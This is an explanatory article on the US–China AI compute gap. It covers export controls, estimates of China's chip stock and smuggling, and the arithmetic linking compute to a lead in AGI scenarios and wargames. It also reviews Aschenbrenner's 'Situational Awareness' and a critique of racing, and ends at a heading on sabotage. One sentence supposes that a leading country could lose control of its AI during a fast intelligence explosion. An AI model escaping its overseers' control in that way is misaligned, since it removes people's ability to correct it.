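# The US–China compute gap in AGI scenarios and wargames

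## What the compute gap is and what a scenario does with it

The US–China compute gap is the difference between the compute available to the United States and the compute available to China. "Compute" means the processing power of chips suited to training and running AI models. The American total is several times the Chinese one. A chart in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, put the US share at 77% and China's at 12%.

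Scenarios and tabletop exercises about the future of AI both rely heavily on this gap. Scenarios describe, often date by date, how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) might arrive. The best-known example is *AI 2027*. In tabletop exercises, participants play governments and AI companies in the same situation. Both usually start with the United States well ahead in chips. The question is then whether that lead gives it time to make the systems safe or only a better starting position in a race.

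### What the chips do

Training is the most familiar use of chips. An AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, the *model weights*, and during training the chips do the arithmetic that adjusts those numbers. Researchers also use chips for experiments, testing new ideas in smaller runs before trying them in a large one. Every answer from a finished model also takes computation, so a developer with more chips can run more copies at once.

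The split between these uses explains why China can produce good models with far fewer chips. RAND pointed out that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training their best models. A country with a small total can therefore still give one project what it needs. RAND compares this to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can make a flagship product but not a wide range of products or large volumes. With fewer chips, China can run fewer experiments, support fewer serious developers and serve fewer users.

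That loss grows if models become good enough to do the work of employees, because the number of these AI workers a country can run depends directly on its chips. RAND listed AI research among the jobs they might do, and most of the scenarios depend on this possibility. Chips can run AI systems that speed up AI research, which yields better systems that speed it up further. If this loop is strong enough, the result is a period called an *intelligence explosion*.

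Chips differ too much for a simple count to mean much, so the usual unit is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), the processing performance of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that was the standard for AI work around 2023. RAND estimated that about 3 million pieces of processor silicon that the Chinese company Huawei obtained from Taiwan through a front company were equivalent to roughly 1 million H100e. The gap in compute can therefore differ from the gap in chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected a threefold American advantage in chips for the end of 2025, and added that the advantage in compute was larger because the American chips were better.

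The H100e unit measures arithmetic but not how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, and Nvidia has exploited that difference in its products for China. The H800 was an H100 with slower links between chips. The H20 had fewer processing cores but kept very fast memory, which matters a lot for running models, so a tally in H100e understates how well it does that work.

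### Why Washington can restrict the supply

Nvidia designs chips but leaves the manufacturing to other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of equipment that prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung are major suppliers of this memory. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit.

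So few companies can do each of these jobs that a government with influence over them can cut off a buyer. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contrasts chips, which are physical objects that someone has to ship, with algorithms and know-how, which spread through published models and casual conversation.

American law applies to the foreign companies through the foreign-produced direct product rule. In 2020 Washington applied the rule to any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, and it later widened the rule to cover more chips and chipmaking tools. Washington also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls on chipmaking machines with its own.

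Controls on chipmaking machines have left SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, without extreme-ultraviolet equipment. It makes AI processors with older machines, building up a fine pattern from several coarser exposures. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* say about 40% of chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80%.

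It is less clear which part of the chain constrains China most. FDD Action, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, names memory, packaging and processor manufacturing as the three bottlenecks in *Secure Line Readout* (2026), and says Washington has little direct leverage over the first two. Yet some experts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for Congress, regard high-bandwidth memory as a key chokepoint. Beijing has reportedly pressed for looser controls on it, which suggests that the controls are hurting China.

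*Export controls* are government limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to another country. The current American controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's licensing office, restricted China's access to both. The limits covered Nvidia's H100, so Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just outside them. BIS extended the limits to the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia brought out the H20. BIS added high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and required a licence for the H20 in 2025. The Trump administration then loosened the policy. It approved H20 sales in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds, and announced in December that it would allow the stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, has officials review applications to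 sell China the H200 and weaker chips case by case, and caps shipments of each product to China at half of those to American customers. Officials presume refusal for stronger chips. Few H200s are now going to China, because Beijing restricted imports and Nvidia told analysts on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China remote access to computing above a threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, puts that threshold at about 750 H100s. In early December three stricter bills were close to being added to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher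 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed them.

### National share, project share and lead

People say "the gap" for three different quantities, and a good deal of confusion follows.

*National share* is the part of the world's AI compute that all actors in one country hold or use. The definition includes use because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia that it could never import. The November 2026 rule targets this practice. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubts that BIS has clear authority for the whole rule, because the agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules.

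*Project share* is the part of the world's AI compute that a single AI developer or state project can use. It depends on the national share and on *centralization*, the pooling of a country's compute in one project. Harithas argued that project share is what matters, because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to match the Americans.

The table shows how much the division of compute among projects matters. It compares the shares of the largest American and Chinese projects, based on RAND's figures, when each country's compute is either split equally among five projects or held by one. The five-way split is hypothetical.

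| | China: five projects | China: one project |
|---|---|---|
| **US: five projects** | 15.4% against 2.4% (6.4 to 1) | 15.4% against 12% (1.3 to 1) |
| **US: one project** | 77% against 2.4% (32 to 1) | 77% against 12% (6.4 to 1) |

The number of chips in each country is the same in all four cells. Pooling alone moves the ratio between the leading projects from near parity to 32 to 1.

Harithas expected China to pool its chips. He pointed to the National Unified Computing Power Network, a state programme begun in 2022 to share computing across the country. He conceded that training a model across distant data centres would require technical breakthroughs, though Chinese developers are reportedly already trying it. He also thought pooling would stop working in the long run, once a single top model needs millions of chips.

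*Lead* is the calendar time, measured in months, that the trailing project needs to reach the leader's present capability. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance, according to CNAS. By release dates, the American lead in that kind of model was about four months.

The compute ratio can be used to make a rough estimate of the leader's lead in months. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months as algorithms improve. At that rate, a project with 1/R of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model after 8 × log₂(R) months, if its own stock of chips stayed the same. The lead would be about 21 months at the ratio of 6.4 to 1 and about three months at 1.3 to 1.

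DeepSeek was only four months behind OpenAI with far fewer chips, which is a reason not to trust the formula far. Developers do not put all their chips into one training run, and knowledge leaks. CNAS reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. RAND expected China to match American models during 2025 despite having far less total compute. A large gap in national compute share can coexist with a short lead in models, as it did in 2025.

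### The chain from chips to a decision

The scenarios differ in nearly every detail, but most rest on the same chain of assumptions. Each country has some share of compute. Its government or its companies centralize that compute to some degree, which determines the leading project's share. A larger share speeds up research, since the project can run more experiments and more AI researchers on more chips. Research speed changes the project's lead, and the lead influences whether the project slows down to make its systems safe or races on.

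Converting research speed into a lead is the least intuitive step. Each project's capability can be measured in months of ordinary progress, or what human researchers would achieve in that time without AI help. If the American project is G months of progress ahead and the Chinese project works at s times the ordinary pace, the American lead in calendar time is G divided by s months.

Suppose the American project begins six months ahead of the Chinese one, with both working at the ordinary pace. Both then start using AI researchers, and for a year the American project runs at 3 times the ordinary pace and the Chinese one at 2.8 times. Measured in months of work at the ordinary pace, the Americans make 36 months of progress and the Chinese 33.6, so the distance between them grows from 6 months to 8.4. But the Chinese project, at its new pace, can cover that distance in three months. The American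 lead in calendar time has therefore halved, even though the Americans are further ahead in capability.

If the Chinese project had managed only twice the ordinary pace, the distance would have grown to 18 months of progress and the lead to nine months. A modest change in the assumption about how chips affect research speed is therefore enough to turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

Theft can bypass most of the chain. Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model on their own chips, so a successful theft erases much of the lead at once without changing either country's share of compute. The compute gap still matters afterwards, because the thief has fewer chips and can run fewer copies of the model. The United States briefly had a rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, part of a wider January 2025 framework that it never enforced, though export licensing would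 not have prevented theft. The November 2026 rule removed it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

In the final choice, a lead limits how long a project can pause. A project three months ahead can pause for at most three months before its rival draws level, if the rival keeps its pace and steals nothing. Whether the people in charge would use that time for safety depends on politics and fear, so it can't be worked out from chip counts.

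### Scenario forecasts, tabletop exercises and predictions

A prediction is a claim about the future that events can prove right or wrong, ideally with a probability attached. An example is "China will have less than 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027."

A scenario forecast describes in detail one course of events that its writers consider plausible, and sometimes the most likely single path. The whole scenario is improbable because it contains so many predictions. If each of the six links in the chain above (national share, centralization, project share, research speed, lead, choice) has an 80% chance of going as written, given the links before it, the chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, and a real scenario has far more than six steps. Its writers can therefore be sensible at every step and still expect events to turn out differently. Writing a scenario is useful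 because it forces them to make specific claims that critics can dispute, such as how many chips China has in a given month and what follows from that.

A tabletop exercise is a role-play in which people act as governments, companies or AI systems and a facilitator rules on the results. The players create the story together, so it can surprise the organisers in a way that a scenario seldom surprises its author. But each session is a single run with particular players, and the facilitator's rulings reflect the organisers' beliefs about how the world works. The compute gap is normally one of the conditions set at the start. If the organisers give China a tenth of the world's chips, the game can show that a player in that position who believes the other side is months from an intelligence explosion may decide to steal its model weights, but it isn't evidence that a tenth is the right figure.

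## How much AI compute China has: the counts from 2024 to 2026

Outside estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about 15%, mainly because they count different chips. The lowest estimates count only chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made. Adding smuggled chips and the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers raises the share to around 10%, and also including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises it to around 15%.

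### How outsiders count chips

There is no public register of AI chips, and most chip companies don't disclose how many they sell, so researchers estimate the numbers from revenue. Epoch AI, a research group whose datasets many of the estimates below rely on, does this using the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report. Its *AI Chip Owners* dataset assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. This works fairly well for China's legal purchases, because almost all H800s and H20s went to Chinese customers.

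The method leaves out smuggled chips and credits rented chips to the cloud companies that own them. It also counts a chip when the vendor books the sale, which may be months before anyone switches it on. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those would have been running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

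Other researchers list large clusters using public information. These lists show where the chips are but not who uses them, and they depend on owners disclosing their clusters. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch's data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. They left China out of their chart of clusters planned up to 2030 because they had so little information.

Satellite images help with sites whose owners say little. Analysts estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, then work out how many chips that power could run. But the images don't show which chips are inside, and the count depends heavily on the type of chip.

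Customs records can include chips that appear in no company's accounts, but they are messy. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about 10%, so it should import about 15%, but it reports importing 3%. This is probably because many chips arrive inside servers and phones, which are recorded under other customs headings. Anyone who counts AI chips from customs records therefore has to estimate what is inside the servers.

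### The main estimates

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used the cluster method, put 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. Lennart Heim's RAND commentary, published a month later, gave figures of 77% and 12%.

The more recent figures for China are mostly lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%. In October 2026 Epoch added an estimate based on customs records and domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises this estimate as 72% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

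The broadest count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to add up every chip that Chinese companies can use. It arrives at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

- about 460,000 from legal purchases abroad
- about 452,000 from smuggling
- about 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers, mostly Huawei
- about 1,026,000 from remote access to chips in other countries

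ChinaTalk calls the last item "the mother of all uncertainties". The estimate rests on partial information about data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, plus a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. A companion article independently reached nearly the same total by estimating how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but ChinaTalk still strongly doubts that the total is accurate far beyond the order of magnitude.

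| Estimate | Published | US | China | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | 75% | 15% | Known large clusters, by location |
| RAND | May 2025 | 77% | 12% | Total compute |
| Epoch AI, owners | April 2026 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | Chips bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, without smuggling or rental |
| ChinaTalk | early 2026 | not given | about 14% (9–24%) | Everything Chinese companies can use |
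| Epoch AI, customs | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Where chips have ended up since 2022 |

The recent figures are more consistent than they seem. Epoch's count by owner gives China a little over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That count omits the smaller Chinese chipmakers, which add about 200,000 on ChinaTalk's figures. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling adds another 660,000, bringing the total to about 1.9 million, or just under 10% of an assumed world total of 20 million. Including ChinaTalk's figure for chips that China uses remotely raises China's total to about 2.9 million, or just under 15%.

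For a scenario set in peacetime, the higher share is the better guide to what Chinese companies can do, because it includes the rented chips that help them build models today. In a crisis, Washington could try to cut off those chips, and if it succeeded, China would have to manage with about 10%.

### Gigawatts, H100-equivalents and EFLOPS

China's share of the world's AI compute can double depending on the unit used to measure it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives China 11.5% in gigawatts of power but only about 5% in H100e. The shares differ because Chinese hardware does less computing with the same electricity. China has 0.13 times as much compute as the rest of the world combined when measured in gigawatts (11.5 divided by 88.5), and 0.053 times as much in H100e (5 divided by 95). These ratios imply that a watt of Chinese-owned hardware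 does about 40% as much computing as a watt elsewhere.

Europe 2031 uses gigawatts because it mainly compares Europe with the United States, which run the same chips, and because governments plan power grids in gigawatts. H100e is the better unit for comparing the United States and China because it measures computing capacity rather than the electricity used to run it.

H100e figures can misstate how useful a chip is. Epoch counts only a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought come to about 224,000 H100e, although according to ChinaTalk an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models. The measure overstates Huawei's chips, which reach less of their rated speed in practice because their software is immature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese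 chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

Official Chinese totals are in EFLOPS (a billion billion operations per second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. The figure comes from an industry conference in China and counts operations on 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an EFLOPS at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. 788 EFLOPS would therefore be about 800,000 H100e at 16 bits but about 400,000 at 8 bits, and many totals are quoted without their precision.

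The counts also differ in what they include. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a national goal of 105 EFLOPS of AI compute for 2025, then identifies more than 750 EFLOPS of projected overall capacity. For the end of 2025, the market research company IDC projected 1,037 EFLOPS, while a Chinese government speech that a ChinaTalk reader found claims 1,590. Without a list of the chips counted in such a total, outsiders cannot tell how much of it is AI hardware, how much is old and how much is still under construction.

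### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's compute and about a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. In May 2025, RAND wrote that estimates of smuggling typically ran to tens of thousands of chips, which now looks far too low.

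Epoch estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways and combined the results. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were sent to China, nearly 300,000 H100e. It reduced that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), which gave about 700,000.

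The export-side estimate depends mostly on the detection rate, and there is little evidence for that rate. Epoch puts it between 10% and 80%, and bases its central guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips allegedly diverted. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but explicitly state only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported.

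Other estimates are close to Epoch's. CNAS researchers put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100e through 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used CNAS's method to model the grey market. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

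Customs data are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 H100e, all through Malaysia alone. The other estimates may already include some of these servers, but the figure makes a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands easier to believe.

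### What Nvidia sold to China in 2026

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026. By May the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. But Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, because the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

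Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that this figure covers all licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and that Nvidia gave no separate figure for the H200.

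Most of the H200s seem not to have entered mainland China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing two unnamed people, says about 600,000 are in storage in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies have received about 10,000 each. An H200 counts as roughly one H100e, so the stockpile would be nearly as large as Epoch's estimate of all the compute smuggled through 2025. A count based on sales could already include these chips in China's total, even though they are still in storage.

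The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on mainland China's unofficial market in late 2025, or roughly $37,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips. Nvidia may have booked the others in earlier quarters or sold them to intermediaries elsewhere, or the two sources may be wrong. The stockpile is best treated as an unconfirmed report.

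The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Only tens of thousands of H200s are known to have reached mainland companies, and Nvidia has now stopped shipping them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow. If those cards arrive, the counts for 2027 will have to include them.

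The November rule on remote access could matter more than the H200 in the short run, because it targets what may be China's largest source of compute. The president of Tencent said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

### Huawei's output and the Horinger site

Because imports are small, China's share of AI compute depends increasingly on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei would then make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute. Google's own AI chips widen the gap further, with Epoch AI's *AI chips* putting their shipments at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the year.

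Epoch regards high-bandwidth memory as the main constraint. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years. In Epoch's model, that stock runs out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Huawei site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100e, up from 19,000 in June 2025 and 41,000 in May 2026. Epoch projects 141,000 for early 2028.

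Epoch judged when each building opened from signs such as parked cars and blurred colours on the cooling fans, a sign that the fans are turning. It inferred which chips were inside from what Huawei had available. The estimate could be very wrong if the racks are emptier or the chips newer than Epoch assumes. The 7% also compares only two sites, so it doesn't directly measure the national totals. It is more relevant to centralization, since China would have to link many sites like Horinger to match one Colossus 2. Similarly, RAND wrote that a cluster equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, with more electricity and harder engineering.

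### A large gap in chips and a short lag in models

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in chips might suggest. In January 2026 Epoch AI put their average lag behind the American frontier since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, instead compared open-weight models, whose weights are public, with closed ones and gave a lag of four to eight months.

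The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are different, though people often quote them as if they were the same. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies also publish weights and Chinese companies keep some models closed. The open-weight lag measures how soon anyone can download a model with a given ability, while the Chinese lag is the relevant measure for a scenario about two national projects. Both compare only models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any that a company runs only in-house.

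A seven-month lag is less surprising if the follower's stock of chips is growing. The earlier formula gave a lag of 21 months for a compute ratio of 6.4 to 1, but it held that stock fixed. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If the follower's stock also triples every year, while better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, its effective compute grows about 8.5 times a year (3 × 2^1.5). It can then match the leader's present model in about ten months. The leader will have advanced by then, so the lag stays at about ten months. China's share has been falling, which suggests that its stock is growing more slowly than the world's and that the lag is somewhat longer.

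Several things could bring ten months down to seven. American compute is spread widely, so the ratio between the best projects differs from the national ratio. The five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and only about half of OpenAI's went to research and training. Chinese developers may also be training on better chips than those included in the legal counts. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers used Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Distillation is another possible explanation for the drop to seven months.

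Heim thinks the focus should be on total compute rather than the lag, because total compute determines how many AI workers a country can use across its economy. He says the United States has "roughly 10 times more compute capacity" than China, and so can use ten times as many AI workers, though his chart implies 6.4 times as much compute.

Revenue is a crude check, but it is consistent with his view. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free downloads could explain part of that gap, so it doesn't prove that Chinese companies are short of chips to serve customers.

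His argument is stronger if the AI workers do AI research. All the compute inside China at the end of 2025, about 1.9 million H100e, was only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. That has been enough for China to stay within months of the frontier while human researchers supply most of the ideas. If AI systems take over that work, how many researchers each side has will depend on its chips, and the seven-month lag measured so far may not predict the later one.

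## Situational Awareness and Superintelligence Strategy: two early answers

Two early texts differ on the value of an American lead in AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States needs a lead long enough to leave time for safety. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a lead protects nobody, because a rival can sabotage the leading project. Both texts are about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and both describe an intelligence explosion as the most likely way to reach it.

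Some of the writers had financial or professional interests in AI. Lawfare, a national security website, reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, Hendrycks was the centre's director, Schmidt was a former head of Google and Wang ran the AI company Scale AI.

### How China could stay in the race

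In *The free world must prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner argued that China could still compete by building more than the United States and stealing what it couldn't invent. Many people in 2024 thought export controls had already put China out of contention.

*Situational Awareness* first compared Chinese and American chips. SMIC could already make chips at 7 nm, the process generation used for Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. Huawei's Ascend 910B performed about as well as an A100 and cost about $17,000. An H100 did roughly three times as much work for $20,000 to $25,000, so China was getting a third to a half as much computing per dollar.

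Aschenbrenner thought a determined government could afford that. He estimated that making the processor accounted for less than 5% of the price of an Nvidia chip, or less than 20% with memory and packaging, and that chips were 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling all the manufacturing costs would make a data centre about 22% more expensive, and a tenfold increase would double its cost. He said he didn't know how many 7 nm chips China could make, but thought there was a reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years.

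Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

The other half of the plan was theft. Aschenbrenner expected the American advantage in algorithms to be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger within a few years, but he thought China could easily steal those algorithms from poorly secured companies. He rejected the objection that stolen secrets are useless without the practical knowledge of the engineers who developed them, arguing that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training runs and that someone could explain the missing ideas in an hour's call. He thought stolen weights would be worse still, because a copy of an automated AI researcher would let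 China start its own intelligence explosion, and China might move faster than the Americans if it took fewer precautions.

### His hardware forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner was right that 7 nm is good enough for useful AI chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's chips for 2026 average about 0.6 H100e each, nearly twice his estimate for an A100. But Nvidia's chips average about 3.9 H100e, so the gap per chip is now more than six to one. His ratio was per dollar, so it isn't directly comparable to this per-chip gap.

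So far, Aschenbrenner has been too optimistic about the quantity of Chinese chips. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and money hasn't solved its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Aschenbrenner had noticed that China still relied on foreign memory and wondered why Washington allowed the sales, which it restricted later that year.

China has spare power but doesn't have the largest clusters, because it is short of chips. Huawei's Horinger site is still far smaller than Colossus 2. Aschenbrenner's forecast that power would be the limit for a 100-gigawatt cluster remains untested, because nobody has built one yet.

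*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, finds his account of computing and energy trends more convincing than his political forecasts. He had expected Washington to treat AI as a national security emergency, and the review cites looser export controls and commercial deals as evidence against that.

### Two years, two months and a six-month delay

Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost tens of thousands. He thinks even a lead of a few months could be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion.

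Situational Awareness argues that a lead matters for safety as well as for military power. It calls two years a healthy lead and says two months would leave no margin. It also says the leading country might have to delay six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe, or spend much of its compute on safety research.

If the rival keeps its pace and steals nothing, a six-month delay cuts a two-year lead to 18 months. A project with a two-month lead would end the same delay four months behind. The seven-month average gap between American and Chinese models would shrink to one month. Today's lead is therefore much closer to the two months Aschenbrenner treats as dangerous than to the two years he treats as healthy.

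Good algorithms could in principle provide the two years. If compute needs halve every eight months, an algorithmic advantage equivalent to ten times the compute amounts to about 27 months. But theft could eliminate that advantage, which is why Aschenbrenner strongly emphasizes securing the AI companies.

Aschenbrenner has little faith in a treaty. When the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain far more by secretly breaking an agreement. He would rather have the United States pull clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

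Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. If AI improves through 30 levels, a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Being first isn't enough if a rival is close behind, and theft or sabotage could keep the gap small. They also point out that a fast intelligence explosion makes it more likely that the leading country loses control of its AI, in which case no country wins.

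### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

A lead gives a country the option of slowing down, but Aschenbrenner offers no mechanism to make it do so. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team, the safety group where Aschenbrenner had worked, is a discouraging precedent. The company promised the team 20% of its secured compute, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke the promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. A government might behave differently from a company under commercial pressure, but it would also be under pressure from a rival.

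Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing to build a lead uses up time that safety researchers need. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is replaced in half the time, so researchers have less time to study it or use it in their work. Tests that reveal danger are also of little use if competition makes it impossible to stop development.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work. But laws, public debate and agreements between governments take time too, and better models won't speed them up much.

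The objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* is weaker against the parts of Aschenbrenner's plan that slow China down. Better security and export controls can lengthen the American lead without making American companies work faster. China may still see these measures as signs of a race and speed up in response.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. The table shows one country's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then as the two philosophers revise them.

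| What happens | Racing view | *Against racing to AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |

On the racing view, a country does better by racing no matter what its rival does. With the revised payoffs, it should race only if it expects its rival to race. If the numbers are taken literally, it does better by holding back when the chance that its rival races is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so that threshold is an illustration.

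The conclusion depends heavily on raising the first payoff from 3 to 5, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify by the benefits of cooperation. If that payoff stayed at 3, racing would never do worse than holding back and would do better whenever the rival raced. They therefore disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about whether countries can cooperate. They think inspections and severe penalties could make cheating unattractive, though they admit that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. They also doubt that a race to AGI had begun when they wrote.

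### The case for deterrence by sabotage

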